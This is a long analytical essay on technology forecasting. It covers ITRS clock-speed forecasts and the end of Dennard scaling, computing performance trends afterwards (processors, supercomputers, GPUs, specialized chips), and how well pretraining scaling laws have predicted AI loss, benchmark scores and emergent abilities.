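By 2005 ITRS no longer forecast a steep fall in voltage, and it held maximum power flat from 2008. Both changes implied slower clocks, but ITRS raised its clock speed forecast for 2007 by 38%. Nearly all of the increase came from shortening the assumed clock cycle from at least 16 gate delays in the 2001 edition to 12 in the 2005 edition, which alone makes the clock a third faster. Designers were already moving away from shorter cycles. In 2004 Intel had cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, two planned successors to the Pentium 4.

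The 2005 figures don't fit together, as the power formula shows. Between 2008 and 2020, the tables have transistor density rising 16-fold, feature size shrinking about fourfold, voltage falling from 1.0 to 0.7 volts and clocks rising 6.7-fold. If capacitance per transistor shrinks in line with feature size, power for the same area of chip should rise by

$$16\times\frac{1}{4}\times0.7^2\times6.7\approx13.$$

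But power stays at 198 W in the tables. To meet that limit, designers would have had to reduce the share of transistors switching at each clock tick 13-fold in 12 years, or find equivalent savings. Danowitz and colleagues found total savings of about eightfold between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, and those savings had stopped growing.

In 2007 ITRS cut its forecast of clock growth to about 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of about 200 W per chip. Its starting point of 4.7 GHz was realistic for the fastest products, since IBM's POWER6 server processor sold at that speed. But with the new figures, the formula still gives a fourfold rise in power between 2008 and 2020, so the forecast depended on large power savings that nobody had yet found. It also forecast clocks of 14.3 GHz for 2022, but the fastest processors on sale that year peaked below 6 GHz.

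Unusually, ITRS's forecasts of 2007 clock speed got worse as 2007 approached. The forecast made six years ahead was 2 GHz higher than the 4.7 GHz that ITRS later adopted for 2007, and the one made two years ahead was 4.6 GHz higher. The additional data didn't help because ITRS kept the rule that clock speed would rise as fast as transistor speed, and updated only the numbers that went into it.

### Targets or predictions?

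Sebastian Nickel, a researcher who compared the early editions of the roadmap, found the clock forecasts up to 2005 far too optimistic. He was puzzled that the roadmap did not list maximum power as a limit on clock speed until 2007. Nickel also thought that the voltage forecasts became much more pessimistic in 2007, but the tables show that the large revision had already happened by 2005. This makes the delay more puzzling, because ITRS had accepted the cause of the slowdown at least two years before it accepted the slowdown itself.

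Nickel was careful about blaming the forecasters, because the ITRS presented its numbers as targets and marked many as having no known solution. He emailed people in the industry to ask whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict the breakdown, or only ambitious targets that the industry eventually had to abandon. Most replies explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question. He wrote that predicting the future is difficult and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game," and he declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts.

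There is good evidence that the roadmap's numbers were partly targets, which are of little use for directing research if everyone is sure to meet them. Allan and colleagues, who worked on the roadmap, described it as a challenge to identify what the industry would need to keep following Moore's law. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that Bob Doering, a member of the roadmap's governing committee, called the 2005 proposal "significantly more aggressive" than earlier versions on several measures of scaling.

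But ITRS also offered the numbers as forecasts. The foreword to its *Executive Summary* (2001) says the document "predicts the main trends" of the next 15 years, and Allan and colleagues described the contents as the industry's "best current estimate" of its research needs.

The 2007 revision helps to separate the two. ITRS kept its target of 17% a year for the speed of individual transistors and lowered only its figures for the clock speed of whole chips. The objection is therefore convincing for transistor speed, which engineers were still trying to raise, but much weaker for clock speed. The 2005 figure of about 9 GHz for 2007 is especially hard to defend as a target. On the roadmap's schedule, manufacturers introduce a processor two or three years before they produce it in volume, so chips for 2007 were already appearing in 2005, and none ran at close to 9 GHz.

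Dennard's remark suggests why the numbers were too high. A chipmaker that prepares for progress that never comes wastes some research money, while one that gives up too early may lose its business. When giving up too early is the worse mistake, it is reasonable to plan for more progress than one expects, but anyone who reads the plan as a forecast will expect too much. An AI company's published plans could be biased in the same way, although for safety planning this would be the less harmful error, since it leads to tests that are ready too soon.

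### The limit, its date and what came next

People in the industry knew that scaling had a limit. Dennard had already pointed out in his 1974 paper that transistor leakage doesn't scale with a transistor's other properties, and Nickel concluded that engineers were well aware of such problems long before they became critical. In 2002 Edward Nowak, a researcher at IBM, published an article about maintaining the benefits of scaling "when scaling bogs down". The National Research Council cites this article on leakage.

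Predicting when Dennard scaling would end was much harder than predicting that it would end. The date depended on how much heat customers would accept, how much power designers could save, and whether someone would invent a way around the problem, none of which follows from the physics of leakage. With power density doubling each generation, a fourfold error in estimating what designers could save would shift the predicted date by two generations, or about four to six years.

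The forecasters also had a historical reason for optimism. The industry had already moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. By the early 1980s, chips' power consumption was rising fast, and a 7 W processor counted as extremely hot. Designers then moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when switching, and cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. A forecaster who looked only at this record would have expected another new technology to solve the power problem around 2004.

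In the 1980s, manufacturers already had a working replacement in CMOS, which was slower than its rivals but improved over the next two decades. No comparable technology was ready in the 2000s. The National Research Council noted that many of the candidates also controlled electrons with an energy barrier, so they would face power limits too. Someone in 2003 trying to predict when the trend would end would have learned more by asking which replacements engineers could already manufacture than by extrapolating clock speeds or counting how often new technology had kept the trend going before.

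ITRS foresaw part of what came next. Its 2001 chapter projected processors with several cores, with the number doubling each generation, at a time when nearly all processors had one. It gave power savings as one of the reasons. The engineers overestimated the clock speed of 2007 by 2 GHz, but they correctly described the kind of chip that manufacturers would turn to in place of faster clocks. How much useful performance those chips would deliver depended largely on whether programmers could divide a program's work among the cores.

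## Did computing progress become less regular after Dennard scaling ended?

Chipmakers kept adding transistors after clock speeds stalled, so computers might have kept getting faster at the old pace. Two long records, SPEC and the TOP500, show whether they did. SPEC is a set of test programs that manufacturers have used since 1989 to compare processors. The TOP500, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by Linpack, a test of how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations.

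### Single processors slowed by half

In *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of their leading textbook on computer architecture, John Hennessy and David Patterson put annual growth in processor performance at 52% from 1986 to 2003 and 23% from 2003 to 2011. Growth then fell below 12%, and it has been 9% since 2015.

Two bloggers reanalysed the SPEC results. In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, Preshing analysed 5,052 results from 715 processor models and found a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004, but only a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* covers desktop computers from 1992 to 2025, with a separate trend for each version of SPEC's integer tests.

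| Estimate | Computers measured | Growth a year before the break | Growth a year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and Patterson | Fastest of each year | 52% | 23%, later 9% |
| Preshing | Mainstream | 52% | 21% |
| The Shape of Code | Average desktop | 26% | 14%, later 10.5% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different machines. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) says that Hennessy and Patterson's curve uses the highest score of each year. Preshing drew a line by eye through popular processors such as the Pentium and the Athlon. The lower figures from The Shape of Code are for average systems, and an average rises more slowly than the record if manufacturers add cheap models.

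The two analyses also differ in how they handle software that automatically splits a program across several processor cores. The fastest SPEC results since 2007 all used such software, so Hennessy and Patterson's later figures include some gains from extra cores. Preshing removed the six test programs that benefited most.

In all three estimates, growth on a logarithmic scale slowed by a similar amount, to between 46% and 56% of its earlier rate. The estimates differ more on the date of the break, which is 2003 for Hennessy and Patterson, 2004 for Preshing and about 2007 for The Shape of Code.

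Experts were slow to agree even roughly on the new rate. Preshing did the analysis in 2012 because the published figures conflicted. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year and then said it was closer to 5%, while a graph from AMD's Chuck Moore showed single-core performance falling. Preshing found that Dally's original prediction was nearly right.

Performance growth after the later slowdown was also hard to estimate from a short record. Thompson (2020) put it at 4% a year for 2015–2018, a rate at which performance takes almost 18 years to double. Hennessy and Patterson, with data up to 2022, put it at 9%, which shortens the doubling time to about eight years.

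### Did the scores scatter more?

In Hennessy and Patterson's chart, yearly growth in the top score varied about as much after 2003 as before, though average growth halved. This is a rough test that assumes each point stands for one year. The natural logarithm of the top score rose by an average of 0.42 a year from 1986 to 2003, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and by 0.21 a year from 2003 to 2011, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

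Whether this counts as less regular depends on the unit. The typical surprise hardly changed as a percentage of performance, but it grew from just under four months of progress to almost nine because progress had slowed. Forecasts of next year's score would have been about as accurate as before, but forecasts of when processors would reach a given score would have been much less accurate.

The biggest step after Dennard scaling ended was a gain of 67% around 2006, following two years that had brought only 18% combined. At the average rate for 2003–2011, this was a jump of a year and a half. For a forecaster who expected the pace of those two slow years to continue, it would have been a jump of more than five years. The result doesn't depend on this one step, because the typical surprise still grows from about three months of progress to seven when the largest step in each period is excluded.

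Processor improvement slowed without becoming steadier, whereas Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that halving the rate of improvement should cut the noise by almost half. The sample is small, with only eight yearly changes, and some of the later gains came from extra cores.

### Supercomputers slowed later

Growth in two measures of TOP500 performance slowed at different times. The Next Platform (2019) reports that the score of the slowest machine on the list, number 500, began to fall below its long-standing exponential trend in June 2008. The combined score of all 500 machines did the same in June 2013. The flatter trend that began in 2008 outlasted the recession, which some people had blamed for the slowdown.

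Erich Strohmaier, a co-author of the list, traced both slowdowns to the end of Dennard scaling and attributed the gap between them to differences in who buys the machines. The lower part of the list is mostly commercial systems, whose buyers care about performance for the price. They delayed purchases or bought smaller machines as soon as chips began improving more slowly. Government laboratories, which own most of the largest machines, have fairly steady budgets, so when a new machine offered too small an improvement, they saved for another year or two and bought a bigger one. The average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months before 2008 to more than 15 months by 2013.

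Strohmaier called the slowdown "a real clean break", with very stable exponential growth before and after it. On this evidence, total performance grew more slowly after the break but did not vary more around its trend. However, adding up 500 machines hides a lot of irregularity among them, as the earlier calculation for ten firms showed, and the buyers' spending also smoothed the curve.

The smooth growth in total TOP500 performance misled at least one close observer. *Reading the Tea-Leaves* (Kogge, 2014), a talk given in May 2014, described that growth as unbroken for 20 years, at about 1.9-fold a year. By the later dating, it had already slowed 11 months earlier. Kogge knew that the sources of growth had changed in 2004, when clock speeds and memory per core went flat and the number of cores started to rise faster. The inputs therefore changed nine years before the total did, and during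 that time a forecaster who watched only the total would have seen nothing wrong.

In recent years the list has also become a worse measure of computing as a whole. In November 2026 it had the fewest new systems in its 33-year history, which *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects with AI data centers absorbing new hardware. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report, counts 27 new systems and a 4.4% rise in total performance over six months, or about 9% a year. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The list therefore shows little growth during one of the largest building programmes in the industry's history.

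### Many cores, and many of them dark

Processor clock speeds rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002. Thompson calculated that at that pace they would have reached about 270 GHz in 2018. Buyers that year instead got a processor with six cores running at 4 GHz.

A faster clock speeds up every program, but extra cores help only if a program can do several things at once. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share $s$ of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among $N$ cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

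$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}.$$

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 10 of those minutes are sequential. Four cores cut the other 90 minutes to 22.5, so the job takes 32.5 minutes and runs 3.1 times as fast. With 64 cores it takes 11.4 minutes and runs 8.8 times as fast. Adding more cores can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the sequential part still takes 10 minutes.

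Each doubling of the number of cores therefore gives a smaller speedup than the one before. Going from one core to two makes this job 82% faster, but going from 32 to 64 makes it only 12% faster. The decline is smooth, and anyone who knows $s$ can calculate it in advance, but $s$ differs between programs. On 64 cores, a program that is 1% sequential runs 39 times as fast as on one core, while a program that is half sequential runs twice as fast.

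Power also limits how many cores can run at once. Engineers call the parts of a chip that must stay off to prevent overheating "dark silicon". In Hennessy's example, a 64-core chip would use 250 watts with every core running at 4 GHz. If the cooling system can remove only 180 watts, 46 cores can run and 18 stay dark. A perfectly parallel program then loses 28% of its speed, but the job that is 10% sequential loses only 5% because the last 18 cores added little to its speed.

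### Graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) avoid some of these limits by running thousands of simple calculations side by side. They originally drew images for games, and researchers later found that they also suited neural networks. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compiles specifications for 4,031 products released since 2000, of which 1,929 are GPUs and the rest ordinary processors (CPUs).

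They found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially, and that the number of calculations a GPU performs per watt doubled every three to four years. This is growth of 19–26% a year, close to Preshing's rate for a single CPU core. GPUs got faster partly by increasing power and clock speed, as CPUs had done earlier. Clock speeds tripled to 1.8 GHz, and the power rating of the top models rose from about 150 to about 300 watts, then grew more slowly as it neared the limits of cooling.

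Clock speeds didn't rise evenly. The biggest jump came in 2016 with Nvidia's Pascal generation, when the clock speed of a leading model rose 43%, from 1,216 to 1,733 MHz. Steps like this appear in the charts for single components, even though performance per watt followed a fairly regular exponential trend.

Sun and colleagues also found that power per unit of chip area stayed roughly constant through most manufacturing generations, and took this as a sign that Dennard scaling still broadly held. That inference is doubtful because designers choose a chip's power rating to suit the available cooling, so power density would stay constant even if smaller transistors no longer saved power on their own. The researchers themselves partly attributed the constant power density to techniques such as turning off idle circuits.

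### One-time gains from specialized chips

Chips built for one kind of task, which can leave out everything that task doesn't need, were hard to justify while CPUs improved quickly. If a specialized chip is twice as fast as a CPU, CPUs catch up in less than two years when they improve by 48% a year, but take nine years at 8%. Thompson estimated that the chip's maker would have to sell about a million to recover its costs at the faster rate, but only 81,000 at the slower one. The slowdown in CPUs thus made it profitable to build chips that improve performance on only one kind of task.

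Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best candidate for a jump. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Patterson, 2023) reports that Google's engineers calculated in 2013 that if 100 million people talked to their phones for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as many data centers. In 2014 they started work on a chip for running neural networks, and they had it in use 15 months later. Google reported that the chip delivered about ten times the performance per watt.

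A tenfold gain equals 10 to 13 years of progress at the rate Sun and colleagues measured for GPUs, enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. But the comparison overstates the TPU's advance. Hennessy points out that the TPU calculated with 8-bit whole numbers, while the GPUs used more precise and demanding arithmetic. The TPU also could only run neural networks trained on other machines.

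The jump that came with Google's Tensor Processing Unit almost certainly didn't surprise the company's engineers, because they had set out to make running neural networks ten times cheaper. Outsiders could not have predicted it from published trends, and they learned of the chip only in May 2016, after Google had been using it for more than a year.

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to determine how often such gains can recur by dividing the improvement of specialized chips into two factors. They used data on more than 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to estimate how much better each chip should be because of its newer, more numerous transistors. They attributed the remaining improvement to better design, including better algorithms and software.

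| Task | Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Custom | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Video decoding | Custom | 64-fold | None |
| Game graphics | GPU | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold |
| Image recognition | Reprogrammable | 9- to 24-fold | Up to 6-fold |

The Bitcoin row covers only chips built for mining. Compared with an ordinary CPU, the total gain was about 600,000-fold, and most of the gain from design came when miners switched to a new type of chip. After each switch, nearly all further progress came from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain in a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that there are only so many ways to fit a calculation onto a chip, and each can be discovered only once. Image recognition was still gaining from design because the field was young.

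Bitcoin chips also improved in a burst, because the early ones used an old manufacturing process and had room to catch up. As mining became more difficult, energy costs became the main factor in miners' earnings, and chipmakers moved from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months to save power. At the usual pace of a doubling in density every two years, that would have taken about eight years. Someone who knew that factories were already making 28-nanometre chips for other customers could have predicted the jump.

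Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected how much further each type of chip could improve before transistors stopped shrinking. They expected another 1.4- to 2.5-fold gain in speed for GPU graphics and a 3- to 130-fold gain for video decoding, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast. They also assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last generation. Manufacturers have since reached 3, so the timing of this limit, like that of the end of Dennard scaling, was harder to predict than its cause was to explain.

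In January 2026 Hennessy said that the first decade of such specialized chips was nearly over and that most of their easy gains had already been made. In his view, further progress requires a combination of new algorithms, AI models and chip designs. This is one expert's judgement, but it matches the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff found in older fields.

### Progress came to depend on the workload

Preshing recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s, almost any software ran twice as fast every 18 to 20 months. Even then, floating-point calculations, used in science and 3D graphics, sped up faster than integer ones, by 64% a year compared with 52%. Over eight years, this adds up to a gap of slightly less than a factor of two.

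After Dennard scaling ended, the gaps between workloads could be far larger. The table applies each field's growth rate to three and a half years, the period the Bitcoin data cover.

| Workload | Period measured | Gain over 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Program on a single mainstream core | 2004–2012 | 1.9-fold |
| Popular games on GPUs | 2011–2017 | 2.2- to 2.8-fold |
| Bitcoin mining on custom chips | 2012–2016 | 510-fold |

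Bitcoin is an extreme case, and a fair comparison would also include specialized chips from the 1990s, which are missing from the SPEC record. Some performance gaps also stopped widening or narrowed. In Preshing's data, integer and floating-point performance had been diverging, but both grew by 21% a year after 2004. Sun and colleagues found that CPUs were catching up with GPUs by 2019.

Even so, the economics favour further divergence. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with powerful specialized chips and a "slow lane" that depends on general-purpose processors. Thompson explained in a talk for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that this split reinforces itself. When a large application moves to its own chip, it no longer helps pay for improvements to general-purpose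 ones. These then improve more slowly, which makes switching more attractive for other applications.

A single benchmark can miss these differences. Kogge noted that leading supercomputers reached about 80% of their theoretical speed on Linpack, a benchmark that suits them well. On HPCG, a newer test with more of the memory traffic typical of scientific programs, the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 reached 1–3%.

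By the 2010s, a forecast of computing progress meant little unless it named a workload. The same industry supplied hardware for spreadsheets and for Bitcoin mining, but performance on the two grew at such different rates that no single rate could have described both.

### How far the case of computing goes

There is very strong evidence that progress slowed and came to vary more between tasks. The evidence that it became less regular is mixed. Processor scores became harder to date, but the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers shifted smoothly to a slower growth trend. The break surprised the roadmap's forecasters, whose clock-speed forecasts missed it, but the makers of specialized chips planned some of the largest later gains.

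This case shows that overall progress doesn't have to become erratic when a scaling regime ends, but a single case can't show how often it does. Supercomputer buyers could also smooth progress by saving up for a bigger machine, an option AI developers don't have when they need a new method.

The greatest difference is that computing slowed down. Date forecasts for processors got worse because growth slowed while the surprises stayed the same size. Faster growth would have the opposite effect. If the yearly surprise had stayed at 0.15 and growth had doubled to 0.84 a year, the typical error would have been about two months of progress instead of nine. So if newer training methods make AI improve faster, the dates of its advances could become easier to predict, provided that the surprises grow proportionally less than the rate of improvement.

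The variation between tasks applies more directly to AI, because it doesn't depend on whether the overall rate of progress rises or falls. Specialized chips helped most with tasks that repeat the same simple calculation many times. AI training methods also suit some tasks better than others, and a forecaster who knows which ones has a better chance of predicting where the next large gain will come.

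## How well did pretraining scaling laws predict what AI models could do?

Pretraining scaling laws have predicted loss very well and benchmark scores with mixed success, but forecasters have seldom been able to use them to tell in advance when a particular ability would appear. This record matters because the better the laws predicted what future models could do, the more forecasters lose when developers turn to other methods.

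### Predicting loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training text and in compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best way to spend a given amount of compute. A developer can spend it on a larger model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), or on more tokens of text (words or parts of words). Their formula is

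$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and researchers fit the other five values to data. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can always tell which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

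The example below uses the values that Epoch AI's researchers Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained when they re-estimated the formula. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, and a given budget achieves the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and its predicted loss is

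$$1.8172+\frac{482.01}{(10^{10})^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{(2\times10^{11})^{0.3658}}\approx1.817+0.160+0.153\approx2.13.$$

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.713 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.314 | 2.13 | 12% |
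| 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.138 | 1.96 | 14% |
| 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.061 | 1.88 | 15% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56% of the loss above the floor. Total loss falls by 16%, then 8%, then 4%, whereas a simple power law without a floor would give the same percentage drop each time. The last column is $e^{-L}$, a kind of average of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next token. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the scaling laws as "poor but predictable scaling". In the table, a millionfold increase in compute less than doubles the probability of the right token, but a developer can calculate the improvement before paying for it.

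Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use more compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, but Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses measured partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules.

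To test the correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, a best score of 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. At that pace, models would have reached Chinchilla's score in early 2024, almost two years after DeepMind published it. Developers had been following a mistaken scaling law, so a jump of this size was possible in the middle of the scaling regime without any extra compute.

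The corrected law also contained errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio of text to parameters in three ways. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the published formula, which came from one of these methods, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the formula's third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The advice to scale model size and text equally still held because the other two methods supported it. But small errors in an exponent grow with extrapolation, and these errors stayed in a widely used formula for two years.

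As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the formula's 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Companies often train well past that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known public test of these forecasts. OpenAI's engineers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with up to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the fitted curve to predict its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

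GPT-4's engineers also tried to predict how well it would write short Python functions. They used the HumanEval test, which is scored by pass rate, the share of attempts that work. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, they extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

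The method works only if every small model can solve every problem at least once in many attempts. It can therefore predict how reliable an existing ability will become, but not when models will first do something that no smaller model has done, which is often what a safety planner most needs to know.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. OpenAI published no advance forecasts for the professional exams that attracted much of the attention. These included a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%. OpenAI said that accurate capability forecasts mattered for safety, and that it planned to register predictions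 for a range of capabilities before future training runs.

### Why loss is a weak guide to single abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one ability can have almost no effect on it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the one-digit answer to a sum. A model that guesses the digit at random has a loss of 2.3 on these tokens. If it learned to add and gave the correct digit a probability of 100%, that loss would fall to zero, but the average loss would fall by only 0.000023. Moving from the second to the third row of the table lowers the average loss by 0.176, more than 7,000 times as much, so nobody could see the new ability in the loss curve.

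Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, wrote that a model's loss is easier to predict than its specific abilities, just as seasonal weather averages are easier to predict than the weather on a single day. Their main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, warned that harmful abilities could appear just as abruptly. They also thought predictable loss makes these surprises more likely to matter, because it gives companies the confidence to invest in large models whose specific abilities they can't foresee.

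GPT-3 had no versions between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a gap in this evidence. The 175-billion-parameter model took about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, equivalent to more than a year and a half of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. Models in between might have shown a much gentler climb, but someone planning safety tests around actual releases would still have faced the jump.

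Ganguli and colleagues raised another difficulty that better curves can't solve. Forecasters can only extrapolate abilities they have thought of, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities because people can ask it to do almost anything. Its developer may not discover some of them until after release.

Models with almost the same loss can also differ in what they do well. The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics, where the score fell from 37% to 32%. A drop of that size in a single subject could be chance, but the formula predicts neither the large average gain nor the exceptions.

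### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed more than a dozen examples and the compute at which each appeared. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the compute and without the design change they had proposed, so experts had mistaken a lack of scale for a limit of the method.

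The thresholds were not fixed either. Wei and colleagues noted that better data or training could give smaller models the same ability. On MMLU, the smallest GPT-3 model to do clearly better than chance had 175 billion parameters, but Chinchilla did so with 70 billion.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued instead that many sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reports that when they gave models credit for each correct digit in an addition problem, rather than only for a perfect answer, the ability to add improved gradually and predictably.

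The 20-step problem described earlier showed the same effect. The table below adds compute to a ten-step example to show what a forecaster could do about this effect. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. Here $p$ rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute, relative to the first model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
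|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

In 100 attempts, the first model would probably never complete the task, so nobody could foresee the later rise from its score. Someone who measures the success rate on single steps can predict the whole table from its first two columns. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used a similar method, based on the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm of $p^{10}$ is $10\log p$, which changes gradually even when the pass rate seems to leap.

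The argument is convincing for tasks like addition, and it gives forecasters a useful method. But when only complete success is dangerous, as with the cyberattack mentioned earlier, a planner still has to forecast the bottom row, where small errors in the forecast for single steps become large ones. If a forecaster expects 90% on each step and the true figure is 95%, the model completes 60% of tasks instead of the expected 35%.

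The conversion also assumes that errors are independent. A model that averages 80% success per step would complete 10.7% of ten-step tasks if its errors were independent, but up to 80% if they all fell in the same attempts. The steps are harder to identify in a cyberattack or a research project than in addition, where they are the digits. A cyberattack or research project may have many routes to its goal, and nobody knows in advance which steps a future model will take.

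Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They found that on six emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still close to chance. They pointed out that this improvement still didn't let anyone predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

Some later experiments found sudden changes even with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU and a Chinese exam. This probability, too, began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed in the random choices made during training. On sums longer than those they had trained on, the models formed two clusters, one clearly better than the other,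 even on a continuous measure of error. If chance decides which cluster a model ends up in, forecasters can at best estimate the probability of each outcome.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will choose it if the three wrong answers have about 23% each, but will choose a wrong answer if that one has 40%. A forecaster therefore has to know how scale changes the probability of the most likely wrong answer as well as that of the right one.

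### How often do benchmark forecasts work?

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method for predicting benchmark scores from compute. Researchers fit one curve from compute to loss, then another from loss to the benchmark score. The fitted values apply only to one type of model and one benchmark.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project to find out how often the second step works. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, was noisy, or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered. Performance on a common-sense test followed a clean scaling law in one project but rose and fell in another, even though both trained models on the same body of text.

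The 39% is a rough guide, because the tasks were not a random sample of everything people might want to forecast. Some of the irregularity also came from limited data. On a reading test called BoolQ, models from one project showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while models from another project, whose losses varied more, showed a clearer one. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make these forecasts more reliable, but forecasters still have to establish that a task scales predictably before they can rely on its curve.

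Predictions look more accurate when errors are averaged over many tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that standard S-shaped curves mispredicted model accuracy by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. A neural network trained on the training histories of other models reduced the average error to 1.99 points. Both errors are small enough for many commercial purposes, but a low average can hide a large error on a single task, and that task could be a dangerous one.

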